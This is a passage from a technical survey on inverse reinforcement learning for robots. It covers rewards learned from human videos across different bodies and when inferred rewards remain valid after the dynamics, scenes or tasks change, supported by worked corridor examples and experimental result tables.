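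Zakka and colleagues tested that case with their method, XIRL. They learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object, then used it to train a simulated Sawyer arm for 200,000 steps. The arm learned faster than with the simulator's success signal alone, and faster than with an earlier method that needed people to pair human and robot frames. According to *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022), XIRL also used the simulator's success signal in this test. When Kumar, Zamora and colleagues removed that signal and moved the goal between episodes, the arm succeeded only 12.5% of the time with XIRL, compared with 61% with a hand-written reward.

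For the pen videos, Zakka and colleagues plotted the reward but trained no policy. The plots looked sensible. For example, when a person left the pens in the first cup, the reward ended at about half its value for a complete attempt. The *XIRL* paper didn't train a policy on a real robot.

### When some of the demonstrations fail

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested XIRL without its assumption that demonstrations succeed. They made poor demonstrations in X-MAGICAL by adding random actions to trained policies, as in D-REX, and kept the same number of attempts for each count of blocks swept in. They trained the encoder on 200 attempts from each of three bodies, then used the resulting reward to train a policy for the medium-stick body.

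XIRL reliably trained the medium stick to sweep all three blocks into the zone when it learned from 200 successful demonstrations per body. The policy trained on the mixed set couldn't get any block near the zone. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the encoder had aligned the last frames of failures with those of successes. The learned reward supports this explanation, because it rose sharply towards the end of a failed attempt. The goal embedding did not cause the problem, because they calculated it from known examples of the finished task.

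They tried two main ways of adding information about quality:

- **Comparisons.** The program received 5,000 judgments about which of two attempts was better, often between different bodies. It fitted a reward directly with the Bradley–Terry model, as T-REX does, and didn't use cycles.
- **Ratings.** The program sorted the 600 attempts into 18 groups of similar quality and ran the cycles only within each group. An attempt that moved one block then had to match other attempts that had got about as far, so the false alignment no longer arose.

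Both restored much of the lost performance and did about equally well, but the ratings needed only about 600 labels instead of 5,000. A program, not a person, generated both kinds of label from the true reward. Few people could reliably sort attempts into 18 grades of quality. Mattson and colleagues suggest a five-point scale for human raters, which would group less similar attempts together.

Neither method matched XIRL trained on successful demonstrations. The policy trained on comparisons pushed as many blocks as it could at once, and its reward provided little incentive to go back for the last one. A third approach learned an embedding from ranked triplets of attempts and did badly, even though it received many more labels.

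The team also measured how well each reward ranked 400 new attempts by the medium stick. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Reward | Kendall's tau | Policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful demonstrations | 0.78 | Best, with all three blocks swept in |
| XIRL, mixed demonstrations | 0.61 | Worst, with no block near the zone |
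| Comparisons | 0.80 | Much better than mixed XIRL |
| Ratings | 0.52 | Similar to comparisons |

The reward that produced the worst policy ranked attempts better than another that produced a fairly good policy. A reward can order finished attempts well and still be wrong in a few states that the robot learns to seek out. When data mix successes and failures, discarding the failures is safest if enough successes remain, since 200 successes per body worked better than any method that used both.

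### Removing signs of the body

XIRL hopes that the encoder will ignore the body because the body doesn't help to match frames. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, force it to do so. They started from Ho and Ermon's adversarial method and split its discriminator into three networks:

1. A feature extractor turns images into features.
2. A behaviour classifier uses the features from two images, taken four steps apart, to judge whether the behaviour is expert. The second image helps because a single one may not show whether the agent is moving towards its goal.
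3. A domain classifier uses the features from one image to judge whether it came from the demonstrator's setting or the robot's.

Both classifiers try to be accurate. The feature extractor helps the first and hinders the second, so it minimizes

(behaviour classifier's loss) − λ × (domain classifier's loss).

The program reverses the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before passing it to the extractor. If the extractor succeeds, the domain classifier can only guess, and the reward can't depend on whether the image contains skin or metal.

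The method also needs recordings of poor attempts in the demonstrator's setting. Without them, the expert images would be exactly the images from that setting, so removing the distinction between settings would also remove the distinction between expert and poor attempts. Learning from human video would therefore require filming people doing the job badly as well as properly.

Stadie and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on a moving point, a simple reaching arm and a pendulum. The demonstrator and the learner always had the same body. The only change was either a shift in camera angle of about 40 degrees or a different colour for the pendulum's pole. The experiments show that the method can remove differences in appearance, but they don't test differences in what a body can do.

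Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, instead use a model that translates what the robot sees into the visual style of the expert's videos. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the result, so it is high when the robot's translated behaviour looks like something the expert would do next. They designed the method for differences in colour and body shape, and for the gap between simulated and real images.

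### Scoring the objects instead of the image

The program can also discard the image and keep only the objects. Kumar and colleagues' GraphIRL runs an object detector on every frame and records a box around each object and hand, along with the distances between their centres. A network then combines information about each box with information about every pair of boxes. The rest of the method is the same as XIRL, including the cycles, goal embedding and form of reward.

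When the training and practice scenes looked alike, GraphIRL did about as well as XIRL in X-MAGICAL. GraphIRL did better when Kumar and colleagues learned the reward from ordinary blocks and then varied the blocks' colours, shapes and sizes during practice. The held-out gripper succeeded 58% of the time with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, while the long stick succeeded 99% of the time with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL. XIRL's encoder had learned to ignore the agent's body but still depended on the blocks' appearance.

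Kumar and colleagues also tested policies on a real xArm robot. They learned rewards from 162 to 256 videos of people doing each task, trained the policies in simulation, and then ran each policy for 15 trials on the arm.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block to a goal | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Reaching a goal | 4 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
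| Putting a peg in a box | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

GraphIRL's lead over XIRL is large. It matched the hand-written reward overall, with each succeeding in 30 of 45 trials across the three tasks. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that GraphIRL did better at pushing, but the difference was only two trials. Matching the hand-written reward is useful because nobody had to write GraphIRL's reward by hand. The simulator supplied the objects' exact positions during practice, so the experiment didn't test how well the reward works when a detector makes errors while the robot is learning.

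Bounding boxes leave out details such as whether a cup is upright or how a cloth is folded. Tracking many points on each object keeps more detail. In *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024), the reward measures how closely points on an object follow the paths they took in a single human video. With this reward, a four-fingered robot hand learned to open a music box in under an hour of practice.

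However, a reward based only on the object gives no guidance until the robot touches it. *HandMimicX* (2026), which trains a robot hand from videos filmed from a person's point of view, also rewards the hand for moving its fingers towards the object, touching it with the right parts of the hand, and holding its fingers in a similar pose to the person's. These rewards make sense for a robot hand with humanlike fingers, but they would be difficult to apply to a two-fingered gripper.

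### Predicting how the objects should move

Filming the same task for the robot's benefit is still work. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, learned rewards from Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, two large collections of everyday video from cameras that people wore. In these videos people hesitate, or stop to do something else. A reward based on the time left before the end treats every moment before such an interruption as further from success than it was. Verghese and Atkeson avoid this by scoring one step at a time:

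1. Select videos labelled with the task, such as opening a microwave. Find the relevant objects and track a grid of points through each video.
2. Subtract the average motion of the background, because the camera moves with the person's head.
3. Train a network to predict where each point will be in the next frame, given the image, the current points and the fraction of the task's time that has passed.
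4. After each robot attempt, compare the predicted motion of the objects' points with their actual motion.

For a point that should move by the vector p and actually moves by q, the score is

max(p·q / (‖p‖‖q‖), 0),

the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if they point in opposite directions. If a point on the microwave door should move 10 pixels to the right and actually moves 6 right and 8 up, the score is 60/(10 × 10) = 0.6. A movement of 3 right and 4 up also scores 0.6, so the robot loses nothing on that step by being slower than a person. If it misses the handle and pulls back with an empty gripper, the door doesn't move and the attempt earns nothing.

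The combined score for each step lies between 0 and 1, so the robot at first delayed finishing the task to build up a higher total, as also happened in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every score.

In the real-world tests, a Franka arm started with a policy cloned from 10 remotely controlled demonstrations per task. It then learned corrections to that policy over 100 practice attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The comparison reward, VIP, also comes from human video and estimates how far each image is from a picture of the finished task. The table shows average success over three training runs with 20 test trials each.

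| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Folding a cloth | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wiping a counter | 40% | 22% | 57% |

Practising with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth run, the arm moved to where the gripper should be at the end of the fold without picking up the first corner. VIP had scored the arm's position instead of the cloth. XIRL also measures distance to an image of the finished task, so it could fail in the same way, although Verghese and Atkeson didn't test it.

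The comparison somewhat favours motion prediction because it used a separate model for each task, while VIP used one model for many. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points on the microwave task. No robot in these tests practised with a success signal alone, so the gains over the cloned policy reflect both the human video and an hour of practice. In a simulated version of the microwave task, motion prediction beat both a success signal and a large general-purpose reward model that gave one score per attempt. The physical results are still the strongest evidence here that a reward learned from ordinary human video can help a real arm that starts from 10 robot demonstrations.

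### When the difference between bodies matters

All these methods try to make the reward independent of the body. The main objection is that the body sometimes determines how the task should be done. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of lifting a cup. The goal is the same for every robot, but the number of fingers can change which grasp works and where the fingers must touch. A person might safely lift a full cup by its rim, while a gripper using the same grasp would drop it. A reward that can't distinguish the two hands gives both the same score just before the cup slips.

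The objection is more serious for methods that match frames. *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that temporal cycle-consistency can be inaccurate when the two bodies differ in speed or style, or when several robot frames correspond to a single human one. Suppose a person moves two cups to a shelf together, one in each hand, and a one-armed robot moves them in turn. The person's two frames embed at 0 and 4, and the robot's three at 0, 1.5 and 4. Numbering frames from 0, the robot's middle frame, with one cup on the shelf, cycles back to an average frame number of 0.12 instead of 1, for a squared-error loss of 0.78. Training adjusts the embedding to reduce this loss, even though no human frame shows just one cup on the shelf.

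Kedia and colleagues compare whole sequences instead, using *optimal transport*, which finds the way to turn one set of embeddings into the other with the least total change. It can match the robot's middle frame partly to each of the person's two. They use it to pair robot recordings with clips of people, then train a policy that takes a human video as its instructions. In their tests, task success was more than 50% higher than with earlier methods. They chose to learn a policy rather than a reward partly because a reward still requires reinforcement learning, which is difficult for complex tasks.

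In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the strongest argument against removing information about the body from the encoder's output, although it concerns policies rather than rewards. If an encoder gives the same output z for a person and a robot facing the same object, a single network that turns z into an action must choose the same action for both. When people and robots move differently, that action is wrong for at least one of them. Li, Prakash and colleagues therefore give each body its own networks for reading and producing actions, and share much of the rest of the model between bodies.

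The argument applies less directly to rewards. Two bodies that get the same reward in the same state don't have to act alike, because each can find its own way to earn it. That is how X-MAGICAL's sticks and gripper could learn from one another's videos. A shared reward causes problems when a state that is promising for a person is a dead end for the robot, such as the cup held by its rim. The robot can learn through practice that the state leads to nothing better, but this uses up attempts. A reward that included the grasp could steer the robot away sooner, although human video can't show which grasps a gripper needs.

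Training a policy directly on human video avoids practice altogether. Li, Prakash and colleagues used 532 cooking videos with more than 28 hours of accurately measured hand positions, and converted each hand pose into an equivalent gripper pose. They trained policies for six tasks, such as pouring and reorienting objects, on these videos together with 50 robot demonstrations in each of several environments. They tested the policies with new objects and backgrounds.

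| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

With 150 robot demonstrations, success fell to 17.5% when human and robot shared the networks for actions, so most of the benefit depended on treating the two bodies differently. Success also fell to 24.7% when a program computed the hand positions from the wearer's camera alone. The accurate positions came from combining that camera with four or five others around the room, and ordinary internet videos don't have those extra views.

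No one has compared this approach with a learned reward on the same tasks. Verghese and Atkeson needed 10 robot demonstrations and about an hour of practice per task, while Li, Prakash and colleagues needed at least 150 demonstrations and no practice. As with ordinary cloning, the choice depends on how many robot demonstrations are available and whether the robot can practise. It also depends on the task, because a reward learned from human video works best when the result is visible in the objects. The two approaches can share techniques. *BATCH* (2026) aligns human and robot recordings with a form of temporal cycle-consistency, but trains a policy on the aligned pairs and never computes a reward.

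## Reusing the reward when the dynamics change

A robot's dynamics can change even if its body stays roughly the same, for example when a motor wears out, someone fits a heavier gripper, or a new shelf blocks a route. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that the robot can then use it to practise again and find actions that suit the new conditions. Economists infer preferences for a similar reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used Danish car owners' inferred preferences to predict the effects of tax rates for which Denmark's history offered little evidence. Even when the task and its appearance stay the same, whether this works for a robot depends on how much of the reward the original demonstrations determine.

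### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential. *Potential shaping* adds the discounted potential of the next state to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the current one:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) is left. (If attempts end, the final state needs a potential of zero.) All trajectories from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 and, as Fu and colleagues recount, also showed that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

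Shaping is harmless under any dynamics if the program computes it from the state that the robot actually reaches. But many learned rewards depend only on the current state and action. The potential of the next state is then built into the reward for the action, using the dynamics at the time of training. Write E_old and E_new for averages over next states under the old and new dynamics. In the new conditions, the learned reward equals

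true reward + harmless shaping + γ(E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)]).

The last term rewards the robot for where an action used to lead.

### A reward that only repeats the old actions

The extreme case is the *log-policy reward*, r(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π is the demonstrator's policy. Under the maximum causal entropy model with a temperature of 1, the value of a state and the resulting policy are

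V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]),

P(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)).

Suppose that V is zero everywhere. The first line becomes log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, so V = 0 is a solution, and it is the only one. The second line becomes exp(log π(a | s)) = π(a | s). The log-policy reward therefore fits any demonstrator perfectly, even a clumsy one, as long as she takes every action at least occasionally.

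This calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, because the value of the next state is zero wherever the robot ends up. It therefore still holds after the dynamics change, and a robot that trains on this reward in the new setting learns π again, the same policy that behaviour cloning would have given directly.

A corridor with three cells, A, B and C from left to right, shows the difference between this reward and a useful one. The commands "left" and "right" move the robot one cell unless a wall is in the way. The demonstrator earns 2 points for each step that starts in C, with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1. Solving the equations above gives her policy, and its logarithm gives the second reward.

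| Cell | Demonstrator chooses "right" | Log-policy reward for "right" | Log-policy reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | −0.19 | −1.75 |
| B | 97% | −0.03 | −3.49 |
| C | 87% | −0.14 | −2.04 |

Suppose a technician reconnects the motor backwards, so that "right" moves the robot left. If the robot practises again with the reward for being in C, it learns to choose "left" and in the long run spends 88% of its time in C. If it practises with the log-policy reward instead, it still chooses "right" and spends 0.5% of its time in C.

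This failure occurs because the log-policy reward is the true reward shaped with the demonstrator's value function as the potential. In the original corridor, C's value is 3.85 higher than A's. From cell B, "right" used to lead to C and now leads to A, so it receives an undeserved bonus of 0.9 × 3.85 ≈ 3.46. "Left" receives an undeserved penalty of the same size. If AIRL's function f can depend freely on the state and action, it becomes this log-policy reward when training succeeds completely.

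### What one environment determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards that explain a policy π under maximum causal entropy are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ is the temperature and v is any function of the state. Choosing v = 0 gives the log-policy reward. Choosing the demonstrator's true values gives the true reward, but her behaviour contains no information about which choice is right.

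Even perfect knowledge of her policy therefore leaves one number per state unknown. The corridor has six rewards, one for each combination of cell and command. The policy gives only three independent probabilities, which leaves three numbers undetermined. More recordings in the same corridor would improve the estimates of these probabilities but would not determine the remaining three numbers.

### What a second environment adds

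A second set of dynamics can remove most of the freedom if the demonstrator keeps the same reward. Her policy in each environment gives a formula like the one above, with its own function v. Both formulas must produce the same reward, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γE₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γE₂[v₂(s′)].

Cao and colleagues proved that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are too similar, and the reward stays ambiguous, if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the reward in the same way. Observing the demonstrator with two different discount factors can also be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

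*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a calculation. It puts the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ in a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state. The reward is fixed up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

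The corridor with normal and reversed wiring passes this test, with six columns and a rank of 5. This makes intuitive sense because the log-policy reward from the first corridor can't explain why the demonstrator mostly chooses "left" in the reversed one, while a reward for being in C explains both recordings.

Some rewards stay ambiguous however many environments the demonstrator works in. Suppose the state includes the weather outside, which the robot can't affect. A bonus for sunny weather never changes anyone's choice, so no demonstration can reveal it. For the same reason, getting it wrong does no harm. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for reuse. Demonstrations from two environments are enough for a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, fitting a reward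 to four experts under different wind patterns. The fitted reward was still wrong, but it led to the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

### When two environments are barely different

These results assume that the demonstrator's policy is known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when the number of recordings is limited, a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still leave the reward almost completely undetermined.

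In one example, an expert wants to be in one of two states, but its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and only a slight effect in the second, so it behaves almost at random in both. A reward with the opposite sign, which favours the wrong state, fits this behaviour almost as well as the true one. The two environments still pass the rank test, because even a slight effect is enough. In a third environment where actions matter, a robot trained on the wrong reward performs badly.

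Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle. For each of two environments, they take the set of reward changes that behaviour there can't reveal, then measure the angles between the two sets. Constant changes belong to both sets, so the smallest angle is always zero, and they use the second smallest, θ. Their bound on how badly the reward can perform in any new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). The bound is about 66 times as large at θ = 10° as at θ = 90°.

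A reward learned in a single environment can provably be reused, with limited loss, in environments where the dynamics are similar enough. This gives some reason to expect the reward to still work on a robot with a slightly worn motor, but not on one with a reversed motor.

The guarantees are too loose to predict a robot's performance. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than the temperature, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments. In a simulated grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour fitted rewards to two experts who faced winds in different directions. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the fitted rewards worked better both in a third wind and in a grid with rearranged commands. However, each expert supplied between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations, far more than anyone would record on a robot arm.

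A roboticist also has to change the dynamics that the demonstrator faces, which may differ from the robot's. Reversing a motor makes no difference to a demonstrator who moves the arm by hand. For the reversal to affect her, she would have to steer the arm remotely. Otherwise, the roboticist would have to choose a change that affects her too, such as using a heavier cup.

### Restricting the reward to states

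Another way to remove the freedom is to rule out rewards that depend on the action. In the corridor, a state-only reward gives the same points for "left" and "right" in any given cell, so the demonstrator's preference between them can come only from where they lead:

log[π(right | s)/π(left | s)] = γ(v(cell to the right) − v(cell to the left)),

where a wall leaves the robot in its own cell. The policy now determines the differences between the values v, and through them the reward up to a constant. A single environment is enough.

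AIRL's state-only version learns a reward that depends only on the state, so that it can be reused when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues proved that if such a reward explains the expert's policy, it equals the true reward up to a constant, and therefore works under any dynamics, provided two conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the training environment must satisfy *decomposability*. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from some common state, and decomposability requires that chains of these links connect all the states.

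The links matter, for example, in a machine that strictly alternates between loading and unloading. Suppose we add 9 points to every loading state and subtract 10 from every unloading state. As in the halfway-state example, these changes cancel when γ = 0.9, so demonstrations can't reveal them. But if new dynamics let the machine stay in a loading state, it can keep collecting the 9 points without losing the 10.

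Cao and colleagues later criticized the theorem for not stating clearly what the robot's actions must be able to do. If there is only one action and its outcome is random, all the states may be linked, but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward because the expert has no choices. Their corrected version covers deterministic dynamics, and random dynamics where each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

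Fu and colleagues also stated a converse, that only a state-only reward can remain valid under every change in the dynamics. This holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action, but not for rewards that also depend on the next state, because a reward shaped using the actual next state also remains valid under every change.

A more practical problem is that there may be no state-only reward that explains the demonstrations. In the corridor, the formula above requires the log-odds of "right" in B to equal the sum of the log-odds in A and C. The demonstrator in the table satisfies this up to rounding, with 1.57 + 1.90 ≈ 3.46. Someone who chooses "right" 90% of the time in every cell does not, because the formula would require about 99% in B. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, a state-only reward has to satisfy many more equations than it has unknowns. A person who dislikes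 jerky commands or tries to save effort has preferences about actions. Adding speed and force to the robot's state can capture some of these preferences, but may not capture them all.

### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues' 2017 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they test the theory clearly. In one, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze where a wall forced it to go round on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the other, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table gives Fu and colleagues' average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

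| What was reused | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy from Ho and Ermon's method, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward. With the state-action reward, the point tried to follow its old path into the wall, much like the robot in the reversed corridor. The disabled ant learned to turn round and crawl on its two working legs, a gait that no demonstration showed, but it scored only about 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

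Leaving out actions was not enough by itself. A state-only version of Finn and colleagues' whole-trajectory method scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant, because it didn't learn the original tasks well either. The tests also suited the theory, because the demonstrations came from policies trained on known rewards rather than from people.

### Choosing where to record demonstrations

If a second environment helps, the experimenter can try to choose a good one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed this early on, comparing the experimenter to a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gave the first such method with a guarantee on how many demonstrations are needed to learn a transferable reward.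 The experimenter has a fixed list of possible dynamics, such as different weights or friction levels. In each round, the program picks one, the expert demonstrates the task under those dynamics, and the program refits the reward.

The program picks the dynamics with the greatest *information gain*. An environment is informative about a reward weight if a small change in that weight would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. The gain compares this information with what earlier demonstrations have supplied. In this invented example, the reward has two weights, one for distance and one for time above the laptop.

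| | Distance | Time above laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Information so far | 50 | 2 |
| Demonstrating with a heavier cup would add | 5 | 0 |
| Demonstrating with a narrower desk would add | 0.5 | 1 |

The program picks the narrower desk because it would increase what is known about the laptop by 50%. The heavier cup would provide more information in total but increase what is known about distance by only 10%. When the reward weights interact, the comparison uses matrices instead of single numbers.

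This rule is partly circular, because how informative an environment is depends on the true reward, which the program is trying to find. The method therefore starts with a *warm-up*, going through the list in order until its estimate is accurate enough to guide the choice. After the warm-up, the worst loss across the listed dynamics shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds, so doubling n roughly halves the loss. A longer list lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow the later progress.

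Dynamics that aren't on the list can add an error that no number of demonstrations removes. This happens when the new conditions depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal.

In one experiment, the list contained 100 small mazes with up to three goals. Active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the result that took 100 when the program went through the mazes in order. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, which had no warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The experimenter can't calculate the right warm-up length from the theory because it also depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget.

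Another experiment used lists of ten randomly generated environments. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method on 1,000 dynamics that weren't on the list. The table shows the worst loss (lower is better), multiplied by 100. "Evenly different" means that all pairs of environments on the list differed by about the same amount.

| Method | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
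|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing dynamics | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Going through the list in order | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the list where the environments differed from one another about equally, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments, and how the program chose them hardly mattered. Active selection made a clear difference only on the uneven list, where some environments were almost redundant.

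The last two rows are evidence against the usual argument for inferring a reward, because rewards learned from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. These rewards could depend on actions, so the result doesn't apply to AIRL's state-only version.

The guarantee requires two assumptions that are hard to meet on a real robot. First, the true reward must be a weighted sum of features that the program already has. In the experiments, the features identified the state and action, so no feature could be missing. A robot that works from camera images has no such list of features. Second, the program must use the expert's true temperature. If that value is wrong, or the expert departs from the model in some other way, the guarantee includes an extra error. The simulated experts in the experiments followed the model exactly.

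The mazes the program chose show how much the method depends on this second assumption. The program often selected mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A simulated expert then wanders at random, which reveals that none of the cells it can reach is better than another. A person in such a maze would probably stop and ask what was wrong, and the program would misinterpret her behaviour. So far, the method has been tested only in small simulated environments. It is easier to apply the broader lesson that recordings in a few varied settings can be more useful than many recordings in one. Villin and colleagues also describe a version that chooses all the settings before recording begins, which would suit a laboratory that can't refit the reward between demonstrations.

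### Averaging over the rewards that fit

When no more demonstrations can be collected, most methods return whichever reward their optimizer happens to find among those that fit the existing recordings. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe this as a best-case approach because it works only if the arbitrary choice happens to be a good one. A more cautious approach is to plan for the worst of the rewards that fit, but this can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose planning for the average of these rewards, which they call the *centroid*.

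The average is convenient because a policy's return is a sum of rewards. If a policy earns 4 points under one reward and 10 under another, it earns 7 under their average. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the highest average return across all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and the robot needs to plan only once. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for this average, called the centroid, and estimate it from recorded demonstrations without any practice by the robot.

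However, the set of rewards that fit the demonstration is unbounded, so we must choose a bounded part of it before we can take an average. In the first cup example, every laptop penalty w above 2 fitted the demonstration. When a shelf lengthened the way round, that route scored 2 and the corner route scored 10 − w. If we allow penalties from 2 to 10, the average is 6, the corner route scores 4, and the robot carries coffee over the laptop. If we keep the same demonstration but allow penalties up to 20, the average is 11, the corner route scores −1, and the robot takes the long way round.

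Lazzati and Metelli choose the bounds so that, before anyone sees the data, every policy is equally likely to be the one the expert demonstrates. Treating all rewards within a fixed range as equally likely doesn't achieve this. For example, suppose an expert can either stop or continue to a place with two further options. If all the rewards are random, continuing is more likely to be best because it offers two chances of a good outcome.

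The method still assumes that policies should be treated equally, but a roboticist often has reason to consider some more likely than others. For example, someone carrying coffee in an office is more likely to be protecting the laptop than ignoring it. The method also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a known rule connecting the expert's reward to her behaviour.

Averaging the fitting rewards can reproduce the log-policy reward. Under maximum causal entropy, these rewards differ only in the function v. If the rewards being averaged include one with −v for every one with v, the v terms cancel and the average is λ log π(a | s). A robot trained on that average in the reversed corridor, with the same entropy bonus, would go the wrong way.

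## Reusing the reward when the scene, the objects or the task change

A reward can fail in a new room even if the robot and its dynamics stay the same. The weights fitted earlier to ten recordings of the cup job were −1.946 per metre of travel and −3.199 per second above the laptop. In the new room, the direct path is still 1 metre long and spends one second above the laptop, but the only path around the laptop is 5 metres long, so the reward favours the direct path.

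| Path | Return | exp(return) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1.946 − 3.199 = −5.145 | 0.00583 | 99% |
| Detour | 5 × −1.946 = −9.730 | 0.00006 | 1% |

A robot that samples from this model crosses the laptop 99% of the time, and one that maximizes the reward always crosses it. In the original room, the person went around the laptop in eight out of ten recordings.

She too might cross the laptop in the new room. We can't tell from the recordings, because her detours usually added only 1 metre to the direct path and never more than 2. The calculation assumes that a fourth extra metre bothers her as much as the first. If she instead goes round the laptop 80% of the time however long the detour, and considers length only when choosing between routes that avoid it, the ten recordings would be equally likely, but she would cross the laptop only 20% of the time in the new room. More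 recordings in the original room can't show which explanation is right.

Even if every metre counts the same, ten recordings don't determine the weights exactly. With weights of (−0.5, −2), which are consistent with the recordings, the 5-metre detour has the same reward as the direct path.

### Rewards that follow the wrong visual details

Someone at least chose the inputs to the cup reward, but a reward learned from images may depend on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the background. If other details, such as the camera angle, never changed during training, the data don't determine how changing them affects the reward.

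Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately linked background colour to preference. They used the Bradley–Terry model to fit rewards to comparisons between pairs of attempts. In a simulated pushing task, the preferred attempts had a blue background and the others a grey one. In a similar task with a wall in the way, the colours were reversed. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds and checked how often the reward scored the better attempt higher.

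| Reward | Pushing | Pushing with a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one task | 23% | 11% |
| Fitted to both tasks | 37% | 23% |
| Fitted to both tasks, with reasons | 79% | 90% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the rewards in the first two rows depended mostly on the background. Fitting one reward to both tasks helped only a little, even though blue appeared with good attempts in one task and bad attempts in the other.

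In the last row, each comparison came with a written reason, such as "keeps a firm grasp while steering toward the goal". The method splits its numerical description of an attempt into a part that lines up with the reason and a remainder. It uses mainly the first part to explain the preference, so the background has less influence. A program generated the preferences and reasons in these experiments, and people's reasons may be vaguer or wrong.

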